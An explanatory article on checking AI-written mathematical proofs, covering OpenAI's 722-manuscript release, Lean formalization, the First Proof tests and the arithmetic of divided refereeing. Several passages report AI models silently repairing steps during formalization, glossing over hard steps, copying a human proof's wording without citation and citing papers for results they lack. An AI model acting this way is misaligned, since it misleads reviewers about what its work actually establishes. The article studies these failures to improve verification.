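# Verifying AI-generated mathematical proofs that neither the author nor the expert reviewers can fully follow

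## What it means that nobody can follow a proof

Mathematicians and companies now use AI models to write proofs of open problems in mathematics. They publish some of these proofs without being able to vouch for every step, and the specialists who would ordinarily review the work cannot vouch for every step either. The model that found the proof (the producing model) is often more capable than any person or other model available to check it, and often the owner has not released that model.

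Two releases in autumn 2026 illustrate the problem. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company acknowledged some results had been checked more than others, and that proofs without a machine-checked version might contain errors. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, but no version for human readers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Anthropic's model Claude had worked out.

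### Proofs, referees and proof assistants

A theorem is a statement that has a proof, which derives it step by step from axioms, the assumptions mathematicians start from, and from established theorems. A proof has a gap where a step does not follow from what precedes it. A gap may take one extra line to close, or it may be impossible to close. Referees, the specialists whom a journal asks to read a submission before it decides on publication, look for these gaps. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, their verdict can take several years, depending on how long and intricate the argument is and how new its methods are. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Cambridge in 1993, and newspapers around the world celebrated it. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*.

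Referees read a written proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical prose. Its author leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply, so a single "clearly" may stand for a page of calculation. This keeps papers short, but it also means that only someone who knows the field well enough to fill in the missing steps can check the proof.

A formal proof states every step in a language rigid enough for a program to check, so the reader has nothing to fill in. David Hilbert defined the idea about a century ago. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives a version in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in that form. Length alone would be reason enough not to,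 since deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms takes more than 26,000 steps, according to Spektrum.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and formal proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), and mathematicians adopted it later. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and Lean either accepts the proof or marks the step that fails.

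Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, instead of starting from the axioms. According to slides from Lean (2026), Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, told Spektrum that it covers almost everything an undergraduate learns. A formal proof can cite Mathlib much as a paper cites the literature, except that a computer has checked every theorem in the library.

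The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a formal proof is valid. People, search programs and AI models can produce a proof in any way, but it counts only if the kernel accepts each step, so developers keep kernels small. HOL Light, an older proof assistant than Lean, has ten basic rules of inference, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) explains that this design reduces the risk of a false theorem to the risk of an error in those lines. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times), programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

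Written mathematics has to be translated into formal mathematics, which is slow by hand. Van Doorn estimates that one page of textbook proof takes several days to several weeks, even when the library already contains every concept in it. In autoformalization, an AI model does the translation. OpenAI used it in August 2026 for ten results of its model Astra. According to the company's own account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then formalized the arguments. A translation is faithful if it keeps the original's claims and steps, including any errors. If the model replaces a wrong step with a sound one without flagging the change, it has made a silent repair. The kernel will then accept the formal proof even though the written one is still wrong.

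### Four questions about one proof

Because of cases like that, "is it right?" is too coarse a question to ask about a proof. There are separate questions of whether a valid proof of the statement exists, whether the written argument is correct, whether the result is new, and whether anyone understands why it holds. The answers can differ even for a school exercise.

For every whole number n, n³ − n is divisible by 6. A manuscript could contain this proof: n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers; exactly one of the three is even and a different one is a multiple of 3; therefore the product is a multiple of 6. The factorization is correct, but the second step contains two errors. Two of the numbers can be even, as in 2, 3 and 4, and the only even number can also be the multiple of 3, as in 5, 6 and 7.

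A formal proof could use a different argument from the manuscript's. Whether 6 divides n³ − n depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6, so a program can try 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and check that the values, 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, are all multiples of 6. This proves the statement but leaves the manuscript's argument wrong. The theorem is not new, since students have met it for generations. Someone who sees only the six values will know that the statement is true but have little idea why. The manuscript's argument, once repaired, explains why: n³ − n is the product of three consecutive numbers, of which at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so it is divisible by both 2 and 3 and therefore by 6.

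A research result can also be correct without being new or important. The paper with Astra's August results ran to nearly 250 pages, and experts who worked through it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. No kernel could have caught the missing citations, because a kernel checks a proof's logic and doesn't compare its ideas with earlier work. A kernel also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

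Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two Lean organizations certified the statement and proof of Alpöge's result within a day. At that point, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, nobody yet understood how the proof worked.

### Length, unfamiliar methods and bad exposition

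People fail to follow a proof for different reasons, and identifying the reason is useful because it determines which checks are still available.

Some proofs are too long for any one specialist to check, even though a competent specialist may be able to follow each step. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts exceed 100 pages, according to The Economist, as quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Most checks still work on a long proof. A group can divide the text among its members, test intermediate claims on numerical examples, or have a computer check it. Mathematicians have long worked this way. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described to Live Science, without objecting, papers with 20 authors who each understand one part and none of whom understands the whole. The main risk is a mismatch between parts. If chapter 9 uses a lemma (an intermediate theorem) in a slightly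 stronger form than chapter 2 proved, the proof fails even though two careful readers may each find no error in their own chapter.

A short proof can be just as hard to follow if hardly anyone knows its methods. Spektrum mentions research areas in which fewer than a dozen people work. Dividing the text helps little here, since every part requires the same rare knowledge. Outsiders can still test the theorem against special cases with known answers and ask whether the same method would also prove something false. Formalization helps a great deal, because a proof assistant's kernel can check the proof without a reviewer who knows the methods. The people who confirm that the formal statement is the right one need to know the concepts in it, but these are often far more familiar than those in the proof.

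Sometimes nobody can follow a proof because it is badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among the October results, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Bad writing does the most damage to checks that depend on reading, because a reader who meets an unexplained step cannot tell whether the writer skipped something obvious or something false. After an hour of careful reading, the reader may have a list of unclear steps and no verdict. Reviewers can then question the model that produced the proof, if its owner allows it, formalize the argument, or commission a restatement, which is a more readable version by another person or model. However, restatements and formal proofs are new texts, and the original may still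 be wrong even if they are correct.

A single manuscript can have all of these problems at once. Formal checking is the best way to handle the combination, but only 127 of the 722 October papers came with checking code, and OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for just ten.

### What good prose used to tell a referee

A referee with limited time also looks for signs of competence. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science in February 2026 that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

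Bayes' rule shows exactly what has gone. The odds that a proof is correct, once a referee has seen that it reads well, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(reads well | correct) / P(reads well | wrong).

If 80% of correct submissions read well and 20% of wrong ones do, good prose multiplies the odds that a submission is correct by four. If a model writes equally well whether its proof is right or wrong, that factor is 1, and the referee learns nothing about correctness from the style. Tao is more pessimistic, since he finds models much better at sounding right than at being right.

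The unreadable October manuscripts suggest that bad writing may also be an unreliable sign of bad mathematics. If some of them turn out to be correct, an editor who rejects badly written papers will reject good theorems too. The alternative is to read the mathematics itself, but the number of qualified readers limits how much can be checked. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

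### Three precedents from before AI

The four-colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852. Gonthier relates in *Formal Proof* that Alfred Kempe offered a proof in 1879 and that the Royal Society took ten years to realize it was wrong, so experts accepted a flawed proof of a true statement during that time.

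Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a valid proof of the four color theorem in 1976. They listed nearly 2,000 map fragments and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked each fragment and confirmed that no smallest counterexample could contain it, so no counterexample exists. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton (2009) judged that the computer's share of the work made the proof impossible for humans to check. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues later found a simpler proof, which cut the list to 633 fragments but still needed a computer. One of them, Thomas, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", referring to the result itself. Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 answered the worry about faulty programs, but it was not meant to explain the theorem and it still relies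 on the case analysis.

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* received 250 pages of argument with over 3 gigabytes of code and data, and assigned twelve referees, who gave up after four years. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it, and the editor Robert MacPherson said of the effort, "We failed", as the magazine *Plus* reported.

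According to an account of the review that Hales and colleagues quote, the referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct in every case, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But they could not reliably check every step, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

By then Hales had started a project to get around the referees, as he admits in a later retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales 2024), where he attributes it to frustration as well as a broader vision. He announced the project in January 2003, and the Flyspeck team declared the formal proof complete on August 10, 2014. It took an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the nonlinear inequalities the proof depends on take about 5,000 processor-hours.

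During the formalization, the team corrected hundreds of small errors, and the most significant error found was in the main estimate of the original proof. The formal proof follows a rewritten argument rather than the 1998 papers. Hales based the new argument on a different way of cutting space into cells, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch that the original is free of error. The conjecture is now a theorem because of the new proof, but the strongest assurance for the original text is still the twelve referees' statement that they were 99% certain it was correct.

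Unlike Hales, who wanted to convince the world, Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself, according to Computational Complexity. Scholze, another Fields medallist, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen that was meant to bring the theory of real vector spaces into "condensed mathematics", their proposed replacement for a basic part of the subject. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he asked for a formal check in a post on Buzzard's blog on December 5, 2020. In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Scholze wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and the study groups he knew of had all stopped short of this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without examining its proof, so a mistake might never be found.

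He also distrusted his own powers of persuasion, because his writing had convinced excellent judges of wrong proofs well before AI models wrote any. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once approved his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake came to light.

Johan Commelin led the team that took up the request. It reached a first milestone in June 2021 and finished on July 14, 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections, and according to the Lean slides, the team verified and even simplified it without fully understanding it. This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone facing a proof with unfamiliar methods, but the team had help that checkers of an AI-generated proof may lack. It relied throughout on mathematical support from Scholze, as the Lean community's *Completion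 of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) acknowledges, and he knew what each step was for. When a model has found the proof, the nearest substitute for Scholze is that model, and the checkers often have no access to it.

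## Checking a written proof without reading all of it

Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts reached mathematicians as written proofs with no formal version, and nobody outside the company could question the model that had produced them. A checker in that position can still learn a good deal without reading every page, by starting with the cheap checks and leaving the expensive ones for last:

1. Write down the exact claim.
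2. Look up the cited theorems.
3. Map which results depend on which.
4. Try special cases and numbers.
5. Look for consequences that contradict known results.
6. Ask specialists to read the parts on which the rest depends.

Failing any of these steps can be enough to reject a manuscript, but passing the first five does not establish that it is correct. Those five spare specialists from reading hopeless papers and show them where to look in the others.

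### The October release

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model, according to Free Press Journal, and sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of discoveries. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the company described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

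A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. One sign error had invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating one obsolete citation. The withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

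Reports differ on who found the error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit did, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts detected it. If the audit found it, OpenAI had the means to catch the mistake before publication but used them a day late; otherwise, the company's own checks had missed it.

The share of the release that remains unchecked is also uncertain. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results in the repository have a Lean formalization. According to Fakti, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification. The 127 papers with checking code are only 18% of the 722. These figures need not conflict, because some are for papers and others for main results, and because OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations. To learn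 whether a particular manuscript has been checked, a reader would need to look at its entry in the repository.

An average can also hide large differences between fields. Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

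Specialists had trouble even deciding what to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University described in The Conversation how a senior colleague there gave up on a paper about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other authors more carefully than he had seen before.

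The number of failed attempts also affects how far to trust a published result. Suppose the model really solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and the company's screening let through 2% of the other 3,700 attempts. The company would then publish 74 wrong families alongside 300 correct ones, so about one published family in five would be wrong. The 2% is invented, and OpenAI has not published the list of unsolved problems that would help outsiders estimate the real figure. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who has asked for that list, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The prompt that Zvi quotes gives some reason to agree with him, because it told the model to "present a full solution" even where a problem was open.

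### The claim and the citations

An exact claim includes every hypothesis, the range of every variable and the order of the quantifiers. "For every n there is a constant" is weaker than "there is one constant that works for every n", and an abstract may not make clear which the paper proves.

Good mathematicians also leave out hypotheses. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal-language translations of theorem statements from 50 papers in that journal, which is among the most selective in mathematics. An audit by AI models then found that seven of the papers had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Specialists supply such assumptions without noticing, but a checker who doesn't know the field should write them down, because a later paper may apply the theorem to a case where it fails.

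OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public alongside the corrected ones, and some of the 14 revisions changed the theorem statements. Two people discussing "the theorem" in a paper may therefore mean different theorems.

The range of values a theorem covers can greatly change what it claims, as a problem from First Proof shows. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research questions whose answers mathematicians have not yet published. In this problem, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight has a coin that lands heads with probability p. Flip all the coins and add up the weights of those that land heads. For which p is this total at least p with probability at least p? *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes this question, contributed by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, with a statement about the solution.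 Milojević and Sudakov had a proof for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they note that one might suspect the inequality holds up to p = 1/3. Either claim could be summarized as "the inequality holds for small p."

Their proof also shows why it matters whether a cited paper proves the exact statement being used. It uses a theorem of Pokrovskiy, which is a weak form of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The full conjecture says that if n real numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least C(n − 1, k − 1) of the subsets of size k also have a non-negative sum, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Mathematicians have proved only part of it. A manuscript that cited Pokrovskiy for the full conjecture would have the right paper, author and topic, but its proof would still have a gap.

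For each citation, a checker should find the paper, copy out the theorem with its hypotheses, and confirm that the objects in the manuscript satisfy them. Looking for the paper exposes citations to works that do not exist. One in 277 biomedical papers indexed in early 2026 contained such a citation, according to a letter in The Lancet that Retraction Watch summarizes. The later steps expose subtler errors. In First Proof, expert referees found AI systems citing real papers for results the papers do not contain, even though the systems included routines for checking citations.

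Sometimes the checker cannot settle the point, because the cited result is too specialized or the manuscript does not give its exact form. The proof-review instructions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) sensibly reserve a separate verdict for a proof that depends on an outside result without fully supplying that result's statement, hypotheses or version. Such a proof is conditional, and the checker should record what it is conditional on. The instructions also warn that another proof of the same theorem is no evidence that the submitted one is valid.

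### Mapping what depends on what

A dependency map has a box for every lemma, cited theorem and related manuscript, and an arrow from each box to the results whose proofs use it. It is easiest to draw backwards, starting at the main theorem and listing what each proof uses. Anything without a path to the main theorem can wait. A loop in the arrows means the argument is circular, which can be hard to notice when the results involved are in different papers.

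In a map of the three withdrawn manuscripts, arrows run from the first paper to the other two, which depend on it. A reader who started with either dependent paper could have checked everything in it and missed the error. With the map, that reader would have known to start with the first paper, where an error affects all three.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) contains a handmade map of part of the release, covering 38 of the 372 families. Its scoreboard records whether each result has a formal proof, whether the formal statement matches the written one, and whether the result relies on other OpenAI manuscripts. The last column matters most here, because a paper that relies on an unchecked paper is itself unchecked, even if its own arguments are sound. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that builds such maps automatically, updating a graph of dependencies as it formalizes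 proofs. Its developers used it on October manuscripts that lacked complete formal verification, and the paper gives three examples from theoretical computer science. OpenAI has said that its future releases will describe dependencies better.

The lemmas to test first are those that every available proof of the main theorem uses. If a theorem needs all of 50 lemmas and each is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, then all 50 are correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A second proof of the theorem makes it more likely that at least one proof is correct. If two proofs are each correct with probability 0.8, independently of each other, at least one is correct with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The gain shrinks if both proofs use the same lemma, and a map of which results depend on which shows whether they do.

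### Special cases, numbers and contradictions

Suppose a manuscript claimed that the coin inequality holds for every p up to 0.4. A checker needs no theory to refute this. Take three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.35. One head gives a total of 1/3, which is too small, so at least two coins must land heads. The probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.239 + 0.043 = 0.282,

which is less than 0.35. The claim is false, and nobody has to find the wrong step in the proof to know it. With p = 0.3 a single head is enough, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the inequality holds comfortably. That is one case out of infinitely many, so it supports a claim about p up to 1/3 without coming close to proving it.

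Intermediate formulas are often easier to test than the theorem, and a wrong sign tends to show up in them. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. If a checker tests a claimed identity between two polynomials of degree 6 by comparing their values at a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, a false identity passes at most 6 times in 1,000. Testing a second random number reduces that to fewer than 4 in 100,000. The test takes seconds, and the checker doesn't need to know what the identity is for.

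Numerical tests are of little use for some claims. No simulation can test a claim about coins with p below 10⁻⁴⁶. Another First Proof problem, from Larry Guth of MIT, asks for a proof that some positive constant makes an inequality true for every map of a certain kind. A numerical failure for one value of the constant doesn't refute this, since a smaller value might work. Several of the headline results from October are also hard to test numerically. One manuscript lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication, which bounds how fast the work grows for very large matrices, from a record of about 2.37 to 2.25. Zvi notes that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice, so timing it on a computer would not test the claim.

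Such a claim can sometimes be turned into one that yields predictions. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) does this for a manuscript from the release. An imaginary quadratic field is a number system made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions, and its class number measures how badly unique factorization fails there. The manuscript's argument gives a lower bound on a quantity that controls the class number. The paper works out an explicit constant for that bound, uses it to compute the fields with class number up to 2,000, and compares the output with earlier data. Agreement would be evidence for the theorem and the program, but little evidence about the manuscript's written proof. The paper is deliberately based on the Lean proof instead.

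A checker can look for contradictions by working out what else the argument would prove. A Möbius band is a strip of paper with its ends joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and he set a variant of the theorem for First Proof. He says the problem stayed open for almost 50 years because people did not know how to use the topological hypothesis, the twist. If a manuscript claimed to prove the bound without using the twist, its argument would apply equally to a strip joined without one, and would show that every paper tube is more than √3 times as far around as it is tall. A drinking straw is a counterexample, so the checker can reject the proof without knowing which step is wrong. To find this kind of error, the checker goes through the hypotheses and asks where the proof uses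 each of them.

Reviewers should not treat a surprising result as a contradiction. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that proving their inequality for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the full Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A two-page proof would therefore deserve a suspicious reading, but it could be right. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee gave one of the prominent October results to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose output described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Unless such a verdict identifies a false consequence or a bad step, it shows only that the claim looks implausible, as any claim to have solved a famous open problem does.

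### What specialists found in First Proof

When the easier checks find no errors, specialists have to read the proof. First Proof provides the best evidence of what they find in AI-written proofs, because its organizers know the answers in advance.

The first batch was an informal trial. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. They had proofs of at most five pages, which they published encrypted and unlocked about a week later. *First Proof* (2026) says that ten questions are too few for a benchmark. The organizers did not grade the attempts or verify that the systems had worked without human help, and left participants in an online discussion to sort the correct proofs from the wrong ones. People at OpenAI used their own judgment to pick some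 of the attempts the company submitted.

The organizers ran the second batch themselves. They chose ten problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages, and checked that several leading models could not solve them in 30 minutes. They then gave four systems 24 hours to answer all ten without further help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on publicly available models. One system lost an answer to a technical failure, which left 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each.

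Thirty experts graded the proofs, three for each problem. They met at Harvard in June and knew the proofs only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They could ask each other for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own verdicts. Two or three of them reported on each proof, and an editorial board combined the reports into one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The organizers separated minor from major revisions with a test that is useful well beyond this project. An error or gap needed only a minor revision if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it so completely that nobody would need to review the fix.

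They also told the referees to rate a comprehensible, correct proof no lower than "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or missing citations. That rating therefore covers both proofs with small mathematical errors and proofs with inadequate citations. A chart from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows the two groups separately.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof in the top two ratings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this figure pools all four systems, so it does not mean that any one of them scored 70%. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven answers basically right. One system correctly solved a problem about random differential equations using an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Guth's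 problem. Three systems solved Schwartz's problem, all by adapting the proof in his earlier paper, and several solutions copied his phrasing and even his labels without citing him.

The AI-generated proofs tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments", so the number of pages spent on a step is a poor guide to its difficulty. A better approach is to ask a specialist, before anyone opens the manuscript, where a proof of the theorem should be hard. The checker can then find the corresponding passage and read it first if it is very short, for example two sentences and a citation. First Proof's contributors had to write down something close to the specialist's answer in advance, describing the general strategy of their own arguments and what was new in them.

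The third batch, in October, penalized wrong proofs. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or better counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege submitted nothing for five problems and scored zero on each, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. Penalizing wrong proofs gives developers a reason to build systems that decline to answer, which saves referees work, whereas OpenAI's October prompt discouraged declining.

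Reading this carefully does not scale to the October release. If 39 proofs take 30 experts, 722 manuscripts of the same length would need about 555, and many of OpenAI's papers are ten times as long. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the second-batch referee reports to test model graders.

### The arithmetic of divided reading

Suppose a manuscript contains one fatal error, and a careful specialist who reads the whole text misses it with probability 0.3. If two specialists read all of it independently, both miss the error with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they split the text to save time, only one of them reads the page with the error, so the probability of missing it is still 0.3.

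Even the figure of 0.09 is usually too low, because readers in one field tend to overlook the same things. They learned from the same books and regard the same steps as obvious. Suppose one fatal error in five is hidden behind such a shared assumption, so that each reader misses it with probability 0.9, while each reader misses the other four in five with probability 0.15. A single reader's average is unchanged, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But two readers both miss the error with probability

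0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.162 + 0.018 = 0.18,

which is twice the independent figure. More readers of the same kind help very little. Ten of them would still miss the error about 7% of the time, almost always because it belongs to the hidden fifth, whereas ten independent readers would miss it about six times in a million.

AI checkers provide some evidence that checkers can share blind spots. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI models missed an error in an early draft that a further checker then found. If each round had independently had a 0.3 probability of missing the error, all twelve would have missed it about once in two million cases. Either the error was much harder to spot than that or the rounds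 were far from independent, which would be unsurprising because several rounds used the same model.

Checks inside one company may all miss the same mistakes. An AI checking system called OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, according to the system's own paper, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision.

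Errors can still go unnoticed where one part of the proof uses a result from a part that someone else checked. On the dependency map, these places are the arrows that cross from one reader's pages to another's. For example, one part may prove a lemma only for large n while another uses it for every n, and both readers may miss the mismatch.

Suppose a quarter of fatal errors are in the joins between parts, which nobody reads, and two specialists with shared blind spots read each part. They miss a fatal error with probability 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.385. This is worse than having one specialist read everything, and even if the two readers of each part were fully independent, the probability would still be worse, at about 0.32. Adding one reader for the joins, who misses an error there with probability 0.3, lowers the total to 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.21.

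The last column of the table gives the chance, calculated from these figures, that a manuscript is wrong after every reader has approved it. The calculation assumes that one manuscript in five has a fatal error to begin with and that readers never report an error where there is none.

| Who reads what | Chance of missing a fatal error | Chance the proof is wrong after clean reports |
|---|---|---|
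| One reader, whole text | 0.30 | 7.0% |
| Two independent readers, whole text | 0.09 | 2.2% |
| Two readers with shared blind spots, whole text | 0.18 | 4.3% |
| Two such readers per part, joins unread | 0.385 | 8.8% |
| Two such readers per part, one reader for the joins | 0.21 | 5.0% |

The inputs are guesses, but the two divided arrangements rank the same whatever share of the errors is in the joins. The extra reader's job is also small. Each part's reader writes down the exact form of every result that later parts use, including constants and ranges, and the extra reader checks that the later parts use it in that form. The comparison takes more patience than expertise, so someone outside the field can do much of it.

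Blind spots that both readers share are harder to remove. Choosing the second reader from a neighbouring field helps, because that reader will not find the same steps obvious. It also helps to keep the readers from seeing each other's verdicts until both have written a report.

A repaired proof needs the same checks as a new one. In another case from the *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-drafted proof of a conjecture from 2022. The model GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews approved it, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated it again. The first error had called for a major revision under First Proof's criterion, so the approvals of unaffected pages could stand, but someone had to read the repair and every place where it connected to the rest of the proof.

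## Why a weaker model's restatement does not settle the matter

Specialists are scarce, but an available model can rewrite a proof in plainer language within minutes. A reader who cannot follow the original can then check the new version instead of waiting for a specialist.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why a restatement is tempting. The company announced the proof on September 8, 2026, as a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it was "not written for humans" and could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

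Most readers who want the proof restated will have to use a model weaker than the one that found it, and that model may interpret the original no better than they did. Its restatement will probably still read well. *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) quotes the mathematician Jim Portegies on the "strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text", and the temptation must be greater when the new text replaces one that made no sense.

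### Sound, complete and faithful

A restatement proves the theorem if it is sound and complete on its own, meaning that a reader can get from the hypotheses to the conclusion without a gap, using only the restatement and the published results it cites. It then makes no difference who wrote it or what it was based on. To support the original proof as well, the restatement must faithfully reproduce the original's claims and reasons.

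| | Faithful restatement | Unfaithful restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is sound | The original argument is sound too | The theorem holds if the restatement is complete; the original may still be wrong |
| One step is wrong | The original has the same wrong step | The wrong step may be the restater's own |

A reader who hasn't checked whether the restatement is faithful to the original proof doesn't know which column applies. If the restatement is sound and complete, that reader can conclude that the theorem is true, but can't conclude anything about the original proof. If the restatement has a wrong step, the reader can't draw a conclusion about either one.

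A reader who does not understand the original proof can still do part of the work of checking whether a restatement is faithful to it. To see whether a lemma in the restatement has the same hypotheses and conclusion as the lemma on page 31 of the original, the reader has to know the notation but not why the lemma is true. Comparing the reasons given for each step is harder, and the reader may need help with it.

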